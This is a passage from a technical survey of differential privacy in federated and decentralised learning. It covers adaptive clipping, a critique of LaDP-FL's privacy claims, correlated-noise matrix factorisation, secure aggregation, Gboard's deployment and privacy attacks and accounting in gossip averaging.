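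The experiments used rank-8 LoRA adapters on TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion weights. They ran for 200 rounds with 1,000 clients, and the privacy guarantee covered each client's whole dataset with δ = 10^-5. In the table, two thirds of ε is reserved for tuning the fixed threshold, while DP-LAC needs no such tuning and uses the full budget. The SST-2 task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

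| Task | ε | Fixed threshold | DP-LAC | DP-LAC without public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 57.9% | 67.7% | 55.0% |
| SST-2 | 4 | 66.8% | 78.1% | 73.7% |
| SST-2 | 8 | 83.0% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| QNLI | 2 | 56.4% | 59.1% | 55.6% |
| QNLI | 4 | 60.3% | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| QNLI | 8 | 67.7% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| MNLI | 4 | 35.3% | 46.3% | 43.6% |

Without privacy, the model reached 92.3% on SST-2, 83.2% on QNLI and 76.6% on MNLI. At ε = 4 and 8, a larger model with four billion weights also wrote better summaries with DP-LAC than with an earlier clipping method.

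Much of the gain depends on good public data. The server used each benchmark's own validation set, which closely resembles the private data. In the last column, clients instead used a third of the privacy budget to report noisy losses, and on QNLI this did worse than a fixed threshold. Results also varied between the three runs. For SST-2 at ε = 2, the lower confidence limit for DP-LAC was 56.5%, below the average for the fixed threshold.

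The private vote could also be improved. On QNLI at ε = 4, the vote produced a threshold of 5.7, but a non-private search found that 2.0 was best. Using 2.0 would have raised accuracy from 62.5% to 71.5%.

### LaDP-FL: noise layer by layer

Layers can also receive different amounts of noise under the same privacy budget. If layer j has sensitivity Δ_j and noise σ_j, the total budget μ satisfies μ² = Σ Δ_j²/σ_j². For a given μ, the total squared noise is lowest when σ_j² is proportional to Δ_j/√d_j, where d_j is the number of weights in the layer. If one layer has 10,000 weights and another has 990,000, and North clips both to the same length, this rule gives 40% less squared noise than uniform noise. The rule is safe because it depends only on thresholds and layer sizes that North fixes in advance.

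Li and colleagues instead choose the noise from the trained weights. In each round of LaDP-FL, a client

1. trains for E epochs with step size η, clipping each gradient to length G,
2. sets the sensitivity to Δ = 2ηEG,
3. selects every layer whose weight vector has a length of at least R,
4. measures how far each selected layer has moved from the global model, as P_j = min(KL_j, B),
5. adds noise with σ_j = cΔ/(εP_j) to each selected layer,
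6. uploads the whole model, including the unselected layers without noise.

For step 4, the client converts the local and global versions of a layer into two lists of positive numbers, each adding up to 1. KL_j, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two lists are. For small weights and small changes, KL_j is about half the variance of the weight changes in the layer. The layers that have stayed closest to the global model therefore get the most noise.

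The reasoning behind step 3 comes from pruning, where removing layers with small weights barely affects accuracy. Li and colleagues infer that attackers can learn little from such layers. For step 4, they argue that another client can more easily reconstruct a layer from the global model when that layer is close to the global one.

They trained ResNet-18 and a smaller convolutional network (CNN) with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each of 400 rounds. The table compares LaDP-FL with Wei and colleagues' scheme, which uses uniform noise, and with AdapLDP, an earlier adaptive method. Each ε covers one round, with δ = 0.02.

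| Network and dataset | ε | Uniform noise | AdapLDP | LaDP-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 58.4% | 73.9% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 70.6% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 10.1% | 38.5% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 41.2% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 10.0% | 35.8% | 38.8% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 63.2% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
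| CNN, CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| CNN, CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 22.1% | 39.3% | 40.4% |

Li and colleagues report an average accuracy improvement of 103%. This figure is relative, and cases where the baseline had learned almost nothing inflate it. For example, the CNN on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.2 improved by 1,176%. The average relative gain over AdapLDP is 6.1%.

They also report 69% less noise than the uniform scheme, but this reduction can't come from the noise formula. Their privacy theorem requires c to be at least 1.43B at ε = 0.2. Since P_j never exceeds B, every selected layer gets noise of at least 1.43Δ/ε, the amount a uniform scheme with the same calibration would add to every layer. LaDP-FL can therefore add less noise than such a scheme only by leaving some layers unprotected.

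The reported noise doesn't match the formula either. With η = 0.1, E = 2 and G = 20, the sensitivity is 8 and σ is at least 57 for every selected weight, far larger than a typical trained weight. Li and colleagues report a cumulative noise length of 275,447 over 400 rounds for ResNet-18. If this is the sum of the lengths in each round, the average is about 690 per round. Adding noise with a σ of 57 to only about 150 weights would produce that length.

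The sensitivity may also be too low, because it is based on one gradient step per epoch. With about 500 images per client and batches of 50, an epoch has ten steps, so Δ is 80 if clients clip every batch gradient.

### Does LaDP-FL satisfy differential privacy?

It does not, because a client sends the exact weights of the unselected layers. If one image changes any of those weights, a recipient who knows the other images can train with and without it and compare the results with what the client sent, so no finite ε covers these layers. The size of a layer's weights is also a poor measure of how much they reveal, since a layer with small weights may have changed a lot during training. If the rule treats bias vectors as separate layers, they are likely to fall below the threshold because they are short. LaDP-FL might then send the output biases without noise, and their gradient reveals the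 share of each class in the client's data, as described earlier.

The selection can reveal information too. If one image moves a layer's length from just below R to just above it, the recipient sees noisy weights instead of exact ones.

For selected layers, as in Khan and colleagues' tumour study, the noise level itself can reveal information because the client computes P_j from its exact weights. If one image makes the update of a layer with 100,000 weights 1% longer, P_j rises by about 2% and σ_j falls by about 2%. A recipient can detect this change almost with certainty when the noise dominates. The theorem doesn't cover this leak because it treats σ_j as fixed. The noise level reveals nothing only when P_j would reach the cap B with or without the image.

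The rule also gives the least noise to the clients whose models have moved furthest. A hospital with unusual patients is likely to be one of these clients, and its update probably reveals the most.

Even without these problems, the stated ε would cover only one round. A client takes part in about 40 of the 400 rounds. Under the linear composition rule that Li and colleagues use, δ adds up to 0.8 over those rounds, which leaves almost no privacy guarantee.

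They also tested an attack in which a curious client trains an image generator against the global model to imitate a class that only other clients have. On CIFAR-10, the distance between generated and real images was 53 without noise, 111 with uniform noise and 121 with LaDP-FL. This attacker sees only averaged models, so the test doesn't show what the server could recover from the exact layers.

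A valid version would add noise to every layer and compute the divergence between two earlier global models, or between a client's last noisy upload and the global model.

### When an adaptive rule stays private

North's choice of coordinates, layers, threshold and noise level in a round reveals nothing new about an X-ray if, given the same earlier messages, North would make the same choice without that X-ray. North then only has to account for the noisy values it sends. It can set σ_t from earlier noisy outputs, as long as it fixes the total μ in advance and stops before Σ (Δ_t/σ_t)² exceeds μ². If the X-ray could change the choice, the choice is itself a release and needs its own sensitivity bound, noise and share of the budget.

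Robust-HDP meets the first condition because the server uses only noisy updates. DP-LAC's loss rule also meets it with public validation data. DP-LAC's vote on the starting threshold uses private data, and this use is counted against the privacy budget. Zhang and colleagues also add noise to the clipping statistics that their clients report.

Yuan and colleagues allow a client to shorten its noise schedule if the model gets worse during training. This is safe if the decline is measured on public data, but not if the client's own exact loss triggers the change. The same condition applies to any method that chooses which LoRA factor to train in each layer.

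Sun and colleagues tried four learning rates and three clipping thresholds and reported the best results, but their ε covers only a single run. In a real deployment, tuning on private data would also use some of the privacy budget.

Prototypes need the same care because the noise on a class average is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of images in the class. With 512 features and 20 rounds, a recipient can estimate the noise level to within about 1% when the noise dominates. Adding an eleventh image to a class of ten lowers the noise by 9%, so the recipient can tell that someone has joined the class, whatever ε is. To prevent this, North can send the sum of the clipped features instead of the average, together with a noisy count. One added image changes the sum by at most the clipping length and the count by 1, so the noise no longer depends on how many patients have the disease.

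## Noise that cancels across rounds or is shared among clients

All the methods so far change what a client sends or how much noise one message gets. Coordinating the noise across messages can improve accuracy further. A server that adds noise in every round can subtract part of that noise in later rounds. If the server sees only the sum of the clients' messages, each client can add a small share of the noise that the sum needs.

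### Subtracting earlier noise

The global model after T rounds is the starting model plus the sum of all the averaged updates, so its accuracy depends on the noise in that sum. If the server adds independent noise of standard deviation σ in each round, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√T after T rounds.

Suppose many phones train a model over three rounds, each phone takes part in only one round, and a trusted server adds the noise. The server draws independent normal vectors z₁, z₂ and z₃. It adds z₁ in the first round, z₂ − 0.5z₁ in the second and z₃ − 0.5z₂ in the third. The final model then contains 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + z₃ instead of z₁ + z₂ + z₃.

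This cancellation weakens privacy. A recipient can add half of the first noisy update to the second, which gives half of the first round's true update plus the second round's, hidden only by z₂. Repeating this in the third round gives a sum that includes a quarter of the first update, hidden only by z₃. A phone that took part in the first round is therefore exposed three times, at strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Since 1² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 1.31, the server must make the z vectors √1.31, or 1.15, times as large to keep the same privacy guarantee.

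The table compares the two methods at a total privacy budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5 across all three rounds. It gives the standard deviation of the noise on each weight as a multiple of Δ, the most that one phone can change a round's update.

| Round | Independent noise: added | Independent noise: in the model | Correlated noise: added | Correlated noise: in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
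| 2 | 3.73 | 5.28 | 4.78 | 4.78 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 6.46 | 4.78 | 5.23 |

Correlated noise makes each update noisier but leaves 19% less noise in the final model, and this gain grows with the number of rounds. In a tutorial, *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) simulated 40 steps of gradient descent in two dimensions. Correlated noise raised the average error in the individual gradients from 1.10 to 1.70 but lowered the error in the running sums from 6.02 to 2.34.

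Cancellation also helps when training corrects some of the noise. In the quadratic example, where each round shrinks the existing error by a factor r, the variance from independent noise levels off at 1/(1 − r²) times the variance from one round. If each phone takes part once and the server subtracts the best fraction of the previous round's noise, the variance levels off at 1/√(1 − r²) times that one-round variance. For r = 0.9, this lowers the multiple from 5.3 to 2.3.

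### The factorisation A = BC

Three matrices describe all such schemes. In this part of the section, the letters A, B and C stand for these matrices, not for LoRA factors, batch sizes or clipping lengths. Let G be the matrix whose rows are the true updates of the T rounds, and let A be the T × T matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Then AG contains the running sums. The server factors A into BC and in effect releases

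B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ,

where the entries of Z are independent normal noise. In the example, with semicolons between rows,

C = [1, 0, 0; 0.5, 1, 0; 0.25, 0.5, 1] and B = [1, 0, 0; 0.5, 1, 0; 0.5, 0.5, 1].

C determines how much noise privacy requires. If a phone takes part once, it affects CG through one column of C, so the sensitivity is Δ times the length of the longest column. B determines how much of this noise ends up in the model, because the noise after round t is proportional to the length of row t of B. The worst noise in any round is therefore

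(longest column of C) · (longest row of B) · Δ/μ.

With independent noise, C is the identity matrix and B equals A, so the longest column of C has length 1 and the longest row of B has length √T. The server could instead add fresh noise to every running sum, which makes C equal to A and B the identity. The product of the two lengths is √T in both cases, so a better scheme has to lie between them.

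In practice the server adds one row of C⁻¹Z to the updates each round. C is lower triangular, so each row uses only noise that the server has already drawn. The updates depend on earlier noisy models, but Pillutla and colleagues explain that for Gaussian noise the privacy guarantee is the same as if those models had been fixed in advance.

### From trees to a few buffers

The oldest scheme of this kind, tree aggregation, dates from 2010 and 2011. It arranges the rounds as the leaves of a binary tree, where each node holds the sum of the updates below it plus its own separate noise. With eight rounds, the sum of the first seven updates combines one node for rounds 1 to 4, one for rounds 5 and 6, and one for round 7, so it contains three noise vectors instead of seven. However, each update now appears in up to four nodes, so the noise variance must be four times as large to give the same privacy.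 For eight rounds, the tree is worse than independent noise, with a worst-case variance of 12 instead of 8. It starts to help at about 32 rounds.

For long runs, other factorisations do much better. One of the best simply sets both B and C to the square root of A, the matrix that gives A when multiplied by itself. The first column of this square root starts 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16. Pillutla and colleagues report that, for any number of rounds, this factorisation's worst-case noise exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the noise that one independent release would need.

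The table uses that unit for 1,024 rounds in which each phone takes part once. No factorisation can get below 2.4.

| Scheme | Worst noise in the model | Noise vectors needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 32 | 1 |
| Tree aggregation | 10.5 | About 10 |
| Subtracting 97% of the previous noise | 5.7 | 2 |
| Square root of A | 3.3 | Up to 1,024 |

The square root takes a lot of computation because in each round the server has to combine all the earlier noise vectors, each as long as the model. Banded matrices reduce this work by setting C to zero beyond its first b diagonals, so the server only needs the last b − 1 vectors of correlated noise. The buffered linear Toeplitz mechanism instead approximates the entries of C by a sum of a few decaying exponentials and keeps one running buffer for each exponential. In Pillutla and colleagues' calculations, its noise with four buffers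 was nearly the same as the square root's.

Later work has focused on memory, which matters most for models with billions of weights. *DP-λCGD* (2026) correlates noise only between neighbouring steps, as in the three-round example, and needs essentially the same memory as DP-SGD. It outperformed independent noise in tests and was competitive with methods that correlate noise across many more steps. Kalinin and Andersson (2026) argue in *Beyond Square Roots* that a one-step buffer limits the gain. They restrict the diagonals of C⁻¹ rather than of C, and report that their factorisation has lower error than earlier ones when the server can store only a few noise vectors.

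### How often a client may take part

The gains from correlated noise depend on clients taking part rarely. If one phone takes part in all three rounds of the example, its contributions to CG have strengths 1, 1.5 and 1.75 with correlated noise, and the sum of their squares is 6.3. With independent noise, the sum is 3. At equal privacy, the noise in the final model is 11.5Δ with correlation and 11.2Δ without it, so correlation makes the model worse.

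Pillutla and colleagues prove more generally that if a client may take part in every round, no factorisation has a lower worst-case error than independent noise. A server that protects the whole archives of North, East and West therefore gains nothing from correlated noise if all three hospitals join every round.

A hospital can still use correlated noise for record-level protection within its own training. If North draws batches of 50 from its 10,000 X-rays in a fixed order, it uses each image only once every 200 steps and can correlate the noise across the steps in between.

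Phones usually follow a minimum-separation rule. Each phone records when it last took part, waits at least b rounds before joining again, and joins at most k times in total. If C has no more than b non-zero diagonals, the columns of C for two participations of the same phone don't overlap. The squared losses then add up, so the total μ is at most √k times the value for one participation, as with independent noise.

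This rule's main practical advantage is that it doesn't rely on amplification by sampling, which a server can't claim for phones that join whenever they are charging. Pillutla and colleagues reproduce an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a network of about half a million weights. Correlated noise without amplification was more accurate than independent noise with amplification for ε of 3 or more. When both methods used amplification, correlated noise was better at every ε.

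An organisation that controls its batches can combine random sampling with a minimum separation between uses of the same record. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) analyses this combination. With random sampling, some records take part far more often than others, and the noise must be large enough to protect them. In *Better Batches, Better Privacy*, McKenna and Ganesh (2026) fix the number of times each record takes part and randomise only the timing. This reduced the error in the running sums by a median factor of 1.54 compared with their baseline, and of 1.10 compared with the best earlier method. Their method suits training inside a hospital or a data centre. For phones, they suggest minimum separation without sampling.

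### How the server can learn only a sum

The correlated noise described here requires a server with access to exact updates. Secure aggregation removes that requirement by revealing only the sum of the clients' messages. One way to do this is additive secret sharing, which splits each number into random parts.

Suppose the three hospitals want to add up their values for one weight, which are 0.42, 0.48 and 0.51. They multiply these by 100 to get the whole numbers 42, 48 and 51. Each hospital picks two random numbers below 1,000 and chooses a third so that the three add up to its value, ignoring multiples of 1,000. It sends one number to each of three intermediate servers, and each server adds up the numbers it receives.

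| Sender and value | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total, ignoring thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, 42 | 615 | 208 | 219 | 42 |
| East, 48 | 377 | 940 | 731 | 48 |
| West, 51 | 86 | 559 | 406 | 51 |
| Sum | 78 | 707 | 356 | 141 |

The university's server receives only the last row, from which it calculates the total (141) and the mean (0.47). Any two intermediate servers together still hold only random numbers, so the hospitals need to trust just one of the three not to collude.

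Another common design needs only one server. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask, which one of them adds to its message and the other subtracts, so all the masks cancel in the sum. If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel. The clients therefore give one another shares of their secrets beforehand, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks.

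### Why a sum still needs noise

Without added noise, the other clients' updates are not guaranteed to hide North's. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) gives a counterexample in which three of four clients send updates whose last quarter is all zeros, while the fourth client's last quarter is not. The last quarter of the sum then exactly matches that of the fourth client's update, so changing one of that client's records can visibly change the sum.

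Earlier research showed that a sum of client updates leaks less information about one client, on average, as more clients join. But differential privacy limits the worst case. For a finite ε, the random variation in the other clients' updates has to cover every direction in which one client's update can move.

Large networks rarely meet this condition. If each hospital sends one gradient for a random batch of images, that gradient is a mixture of the images' individual gradients. The hospitals have 30,000 images between them, so the mixtures can vary in at most 30,000 directions, while a network with a million weights has a million directions. A new X-ray will almost certainly push the sum partly in a direction that no combination of the other images' gradients can produce. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clients still have to add noise, although the natural randomness might reduce the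 amount needed.

### Dividing the noise among the clients

If the sum needs noise of variance σ², each of N clients can add independent noise of variance σ²/N. The sum is then as accurate as if a trusted server had added the noise, but the server doesn't see any single update. In the earlier example with 10,000 clients and a million weights, sharing the noise this way cuts the noise in the mean from 37 to 0.37 times the length of a clipped update.

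If secure aggregation fails, individual messages have almost no protection when many clients share the noise. With 10,000 clients, μ for a single message would rise from 0.27 to 27. With three hospitals, it would rise only to 0.46 (ε = 1.8), because each hospital adds a third of the noise variance.

Secure aggregation works with whole numbers in a limited range, so the noise should be whole numbers too. A client could add ordinary Gaussian noise and round the result. Rounding is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if the client adds enough noise to protect its own message. But when the guarantee depends on the clients' combined noise, the sum of the rounded values no longer follows the normal distribution that the proof assumes.

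Researchers therefore use distributions over whole numbers, such as the discrete Gaussian and the Skellam distribution, which is the difference between two random counts. Sums of Skellam variables are again Skellam, whereas sums of discrete Gaussians are only approximately discrete Gaussian. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* lists client-level experiments with both, including one with discrete Gaussian noise, 3,400 clients and ε between 3 and 10, and one with Skellam noise, a million clients and ε between 5 and 20. The range of numbers also has to be large enough to hold the noisy sum, which otherwise wraps around and gives a wrong result, but a larger range makes messages longer.

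When clients drop out, their share of the noise is missing from the total. If 10% of the clients drop out, the noise variance falls by 10% and μ rises by about 5%. Colluding clients cause a similar problem, because they can tell the server what noise they added and the server can subtract it. Many secure aggregation protocols are designed to withstand collusion by up to half of the clients, according to Zhang and colleagues.

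Dividing σ² by the smallest number of honest clients that might remain solves both problems. Suppose that of 10,000 clients, up to 1,000 may drop out and up to 5,000 may collude. Each client then adds noise with variance σ²/4,000. If 9,000 clients finish the round, the noise in the sum has 1.5 times the ideal standard deviation, compared with 95 times under local protection. The server must abandon the round if fewer than 9,000 remain.

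For the three hospitals, this remedy removes the whole benefit if North wants protection even when East and West both collude with the server. Only North's own noise then protects it, so North has to add the full amount of noise itself.

### DDP-SA compared with purely local noise

The same paper, published in April 2026, proposes DDP-SA, a scheme in which clients add Laplace noise to their gradients and then split the noisy values into shares, as in the example above. The researchers compared it with purely local noise on a very small problem, a linear model with three parameters trained on 6,000 artificial data points, using ε = 0.1 per round. In the table, R² measures how well the predictions fit, and a perfect score is 1.

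| Method | Rounds to converge | Test R² | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2,082 | 0.9999 | 112 minutes |
| Secure aggregation only | 2,070 | 0.9999 | 138 minutes |
| Local noise only | 2,444 | 0.9357 | 172 minutes |
| DDP-SA | 2,436 | 0.9666 | 203 minutes |

The higher accuracy of DDP-SA is hard to explain. Despite the scheme's name, each client adds the full amount of noise that local privacy requires, rather than a share of it, and uses the same clipping and optimiser as in the local method. The server therefore gets the same noisy average in both cases, apart from rounding at the tenth decimal place. The unprotected runs confirm that secure aggregation itself doesn't change accuracy. The difference may be due to chance or an implementation detail.

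DDP-SA adds a second layer of protection, since an attacker has to break the secret sharing to reach each message, which is already noisy. The secret sharing takes little computing time, as clipping accounted for 92% of each client's work. But the formal guarantee is no better than that of local noise. Over 2,436 rounds, the paper's composition formula gives a total ε of about 47 at δ = 10^-4. The scheme also does not handle clients that drop out.

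### Google's keyboard models

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the best-known deployment of private federated learning. It uses correlated noise to train its next-word prediction models. Google announced the first of these models, for Spanish, in 2022. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, and each phone could take part at most once every 24 hours. The published guarantee was ε = 8.9 at δ = 10^-10. In 2023 Google described more than twenty models trained this way.

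Google reports the guarantees as ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, a related definition. For Gaussian noise, ρ = μ²/2, so readers can convert the figures to μ.

| Gboard models | Published ρ | μ | ε at δ = 10^-5 | Highest detection rate with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, 2022 | 0.81 | 1.27 | 5.8 | 15% |
| 2023 models, strictest | 0.2 | 0.63 | 2.6 | 4.5% |
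| 2023 models, loosest | 2 | 2 | 10 | 37% |

The protected unit is everything a phone contributes, so these budgets are much stronger than the same ε would be for single messages.

But they protect users only from people who see the released models. Google's server adds the noise, so users have to trust it with what it receives before the noise is added. For two of the 2023 models, Google also used secure aggregation, which hides each phone's update in a sum. The server still received that sum without noise, so the published ε doesn't apply to the server.

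Moving the noise to the phones would fix this, but is hard to combine with cancellation across rounds, because different phones take part in each round and a phone can't subtract noise that another phone drew earlier. If the first phone sent its noise to the server, the server could remove it.

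## Exchanging noisy models between peers without a server

Without a server, nobody can average all the models at once, so in gossip averaging each peer repeatedly replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models. The entry W_uv of the gossip matrix W is the weight that peer u gives to peer v's model, and it is zero if the two are not connected. Each row and each column of W adds up to 1, so averaging does not change the mean of all the models.

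Suppose a fourth hospital, South, joins the other three, and they connect in a ring in the order North, East, South, West. Each hospital gives a weight of 1/3 to its own model and to each of its two neighbours' models. With semicolons between rows,

W = [1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3; 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0; 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3; 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3].

The table follows one weight of the network, whose mean is 0.45.

| Gossip step | North | East | South | West |
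|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.453 | 0.443 | 0.457 |

The spectral gap of W determines how fast the peers agree. It is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of W, excluding the eigenvalue 1 that belongs to the mean. On this ring the other eigenvalues are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3, so the gap is 2/3 and each step reduces the distance from the mean to a third of its previous value. On a ring of 100 peers the gap is only 0.0013, and the slowest differences take about 1,750 steps to shrink tenfold. If all 100 peers were directly connected and used equal weights, the gap would be 1 and they would reach the mean in a single step.

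In decentralised training, each peer takes a gradient step and adds noise to its model before every averaging step. If w, g and z stand for all the peers' models, updates and noise, and W is the averaging matrix, one round is w_new = W(w + g + z).

### Recovering data from peers further away

South never receives a message from North, but without noise it can still work out North's weight. In the first step, East sends South its starting value, 0.48. In the second, East sends 0.43, the average of the starting values of North, East and South. South's own starting value is 0.39, so it can calculate North's as 3 × 0.43 − 0.48 − 0.39 = 0.42.

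El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, turned this calculation into a general attack. Every message is a linear equation whose unknowns are the peers' private values and whose coefficients come from powers of W. An attacker who knows the graph and the weights in W can therefore collect these equations and solve them. The coefficients don't depend on the data, so the attacker can also work out in advance which peers' values it will be able to recover.

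Training is harder to attack because each round adds new unknown gradients. El Mrini and colleagues assume that a peer's gradient stays roughly constant over the attack. The attacker subtracts its own contributions from the messages, estimates each peer's gradient by least squares and passes the estimates to an existing attack that turns gradients into images.

The tests used a line of 31 peers with the attacker at one end. With a logistic regression on CIFAR-10 photographs, the attacker obtained informative reconstructions from peers up to 28 steps away. With a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, reconstructions were accurate up to 26 steps away. The conditions favoured the attacker because each peer held a single image, the learning rates were very small and, in the CIFAR-10 tests, the attack began when training had nearly converged. Larger local datasets would require an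 attack that can separate the images that contributed to a single gradient.

Secure aggregation among neighbours doesn't prevent this. A peer that sees only the weighted sum of its neighbours' models is in much the same position as an attacker with a single neighbour, and the attacker on the line needed only one.

Direct neighbours are even more exposed. In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) used membership inference and gradient inversion to attack only neighbours. They found that a curious peer could infer membership more accurately than a curious client in federated learning, who sees only the global average.

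Changing the number of connections between peers changes how information leaks but doesn't prevent it. In a sparse network, a peer's model mostly reflects its own and its neighbours' data. In a dense network, an attacker receives many separate models and can compare them. An attacker connected to all of a victim's neighbours can compute the average from which the victim started the round, subtract it from the victim's message and obtain the exact gradient, as a federated server could. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that decentralisation offers no privacy advantage over federated learning. Their comparison covers what peers can see and doesn't include the effect of calibrated noise.

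### Why local accounting is pessimistic

Noise turns the attacker's exact solution into an estimate. The local guarantee assumes that the attacker reads every message, so only North's own noise counts toward the guarantee. This assumption is conservative, since a real peer reads only the messages it receives.

On the ring, South can take East's next message and subtract the contributions of its own and East's previous models. This leaves a third of North's noisy model, hidden by East's fresh noise. South can do the same with West's next message, so it gets two blurred versions of North's noisy model in each round, but never the noisy model itself.

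The table gives the total privacy loss for one of North's patients after 100 rounds, with σ = 3.73Δ and δ = 10^-5. These figures hold if the patient's X-ray can change North's contribution by at most Δ in each round and doesn't affect the other hospitals' contributions.

| Who observes | Squared loss compared with local accounting | Total μ | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who reads every message | 100% | 2.68 | 14.4 |
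| East or West | about 94% | 2.60 | 13.9 |
| South | about 33% | 1.55 | 7.3 |

South learns no more than it would if a server published only the average of the four noisy models. South could subtract its own noise from that average, so the noise of the other three hospitals would protect North, as it does here. North's neighbours, however, learn nearly as much as someone who reads everything.

### Pairwise network differential privacy

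Cyffers and colleagues introduced pairwise network differential privacy, which lets the privacy guarantee differ for every pair of peers. It requires that if only peer u's data change, the Rényi divergence of order α between the two possible distributions of everything peer v receives during the protocol is at most f(u, v). A peer can therefore have a weaker guarantee towards its neighbours than towards more distant peers. In their analysis, the protected unit is a peer's whole dataset.

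Their method, Muffliato, adds Gaussian noise once to each peer's value and then runs T gossip steps. The central theorem gives

f(u, v) = (αΔ²/2σ²) · Σ_w Σ_t (W^t)²_uw / ‖(W^t)_w‖²,

where w runs over the neighbours of v and t runs from 0 to T − 1. The factor in front is the local loss, the Rényi loss of u's noisy value itself. The entry (W^t)_uw is the share of u's original value in the message that w sends after t steps. The denominator is the sum of the squared shares of all peers, which determines how much noise the message contains. A distant peer contributes little to the messages that v receives, so its terms are small.

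Cyffers and colleagues also express the bound using a random walk on the graph, with the weights in W as transition probabilities. The privacy loss from u to v is at most a factor times a sum over the steps, where each term is the squared probability that a walk starting at u is at v at that step.

The proof has a gap because it adds up the privacy losses of individual messages as if their noise were independent, but gossip messages repeatedly contain the same noise values. On the ring, South can solve for North's noisy value after two steps, just as it could solve for the original value without noise, so North's privacy loss to South is the full local loss. The formula gives only two thirds of that. For three peers in a row, it gives only a third of the true loss from one end to the other. After more steps, the formula overstates the loss. South learns nothing new about North after the second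 step, yet after 20 steps the formula gives 9.6 times the local loss.

The theorem's bound on the average privacy loss still holds. Averaged over all senders, the loss towards v is at most T_v/n times the local loss, where n is the number of peers and T_v is the number of messages v receives. The proof of this bound doesn't need the faulty step, because each message gives v only one equation about n noisy values. If 2,048 peers with 11 neighbours each run 20 gossip steps, every peer receives 220 messages, and the average loss is at most 11% of the local loss. This doesn't limit the loss for any particular pair to 11%, and direct neighbours still have the full local loss.

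Gossip therefore protects privacy best when the peers can agree after receiving far fewer messages than there are peers. The table compares the squared error with that of a trusted server at the same average privacy loss, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Graph | All peers exchange at every step | One random pair exchanges at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Expander | 1 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional grid with wrapped edges | √n | n |
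| Complete graph | n | 1 |
| Ring | n | n |

An expander is a graph with a large spectral gap but few connections per peer, so information spreads quickly without many messages. On a ring, peers take so long to agree that the error is n times that of a trusted server, which is no better than local privacy. A complete graph needs only one step, but in that step every peer receives every other peer's noisy value.

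Peers can also use Muffliato to train a model, by running several gossip steps after each gradient step. Drawing a new random graph after each gradient step spreads the privacy loss more evenly, because any two peers are then neighbours only some of the time.

### Counting shared noise correctly

Bellet and colleagues write everything an attacker observes as a single expression, AG + BZ, instead of adding up messages one by one. G contains the gradients of all peers in all rounds, and Z contains all the noise. They then remove the gradients and noise that the attacker already knows. The result has the same form as the matrix factorisation used for noise that cancels across rounds, with A = BC.

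The same expression covers an attacker who reads every message, a peer who reads only its own messages and an attacker who lacks certain shared secrets. In each case, the matrices A and B record which combinations of gradients and noise the attacker can see. When B is not invertible, the sensitivity calculation includes a projection that discards the combinations the attacker never observes. The calculation then accounts for what two messages with overlapping noise reveal together. In the example with three peers in a row, this gives the full local loss.

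They recalculated the pairwise loss for decentralised training with one gossip step per gradient step. The graphs were random networks of 100 peers, a Facebook friendship network of 148, a network of 271 PeerTube video servers and the marriage ties of 15 Florentine families. Compared with the original Muffliato accounting, the bounds were up to ten times tighter for peers at most two steps apart and at least a hundred times tighter for those further apart. For a fair comparison, they assumed that the attacked peer used the same record in every round. The noise didn't change, so these figures measure only how much the earlier accounting had overstated the loss.

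### MAFALDA-SGD

The framework can also be used to design the noise. In MAFALDA-SGD, each peer correlates its own noise over time, so that later noise partly cancels its earlier noise. This works because the same peers take part throughout, unlike phones in federated learning. Peers don't have to share their noise with each other, and the privacy guarantee is local, so it holds even against someone who reads every message.

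The method fits the correlation to the gossip matrix by minimising the product of the squared sensitivity and the squared noise left in the peers' models after averaging. Any party that knows the graph and the schedule can do this calculation before training starts. It needs a lot of memory, which grows with the square of both the number of peers and the number of rounds.

Bellet and colleagues tested MAFALDA-SGD on the Facebook network, using 20,640 records for predicting house prices. They divided the records among the peers at random and trained a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Each record took part 20 times, once every 19 steps, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. At a fixed ε, MAFALDA-SGD's test loss over the last 50 steps was on average 31% lower than that of existing private methods. It reached a test loss of 0.75 with an ε half as large as theirs.

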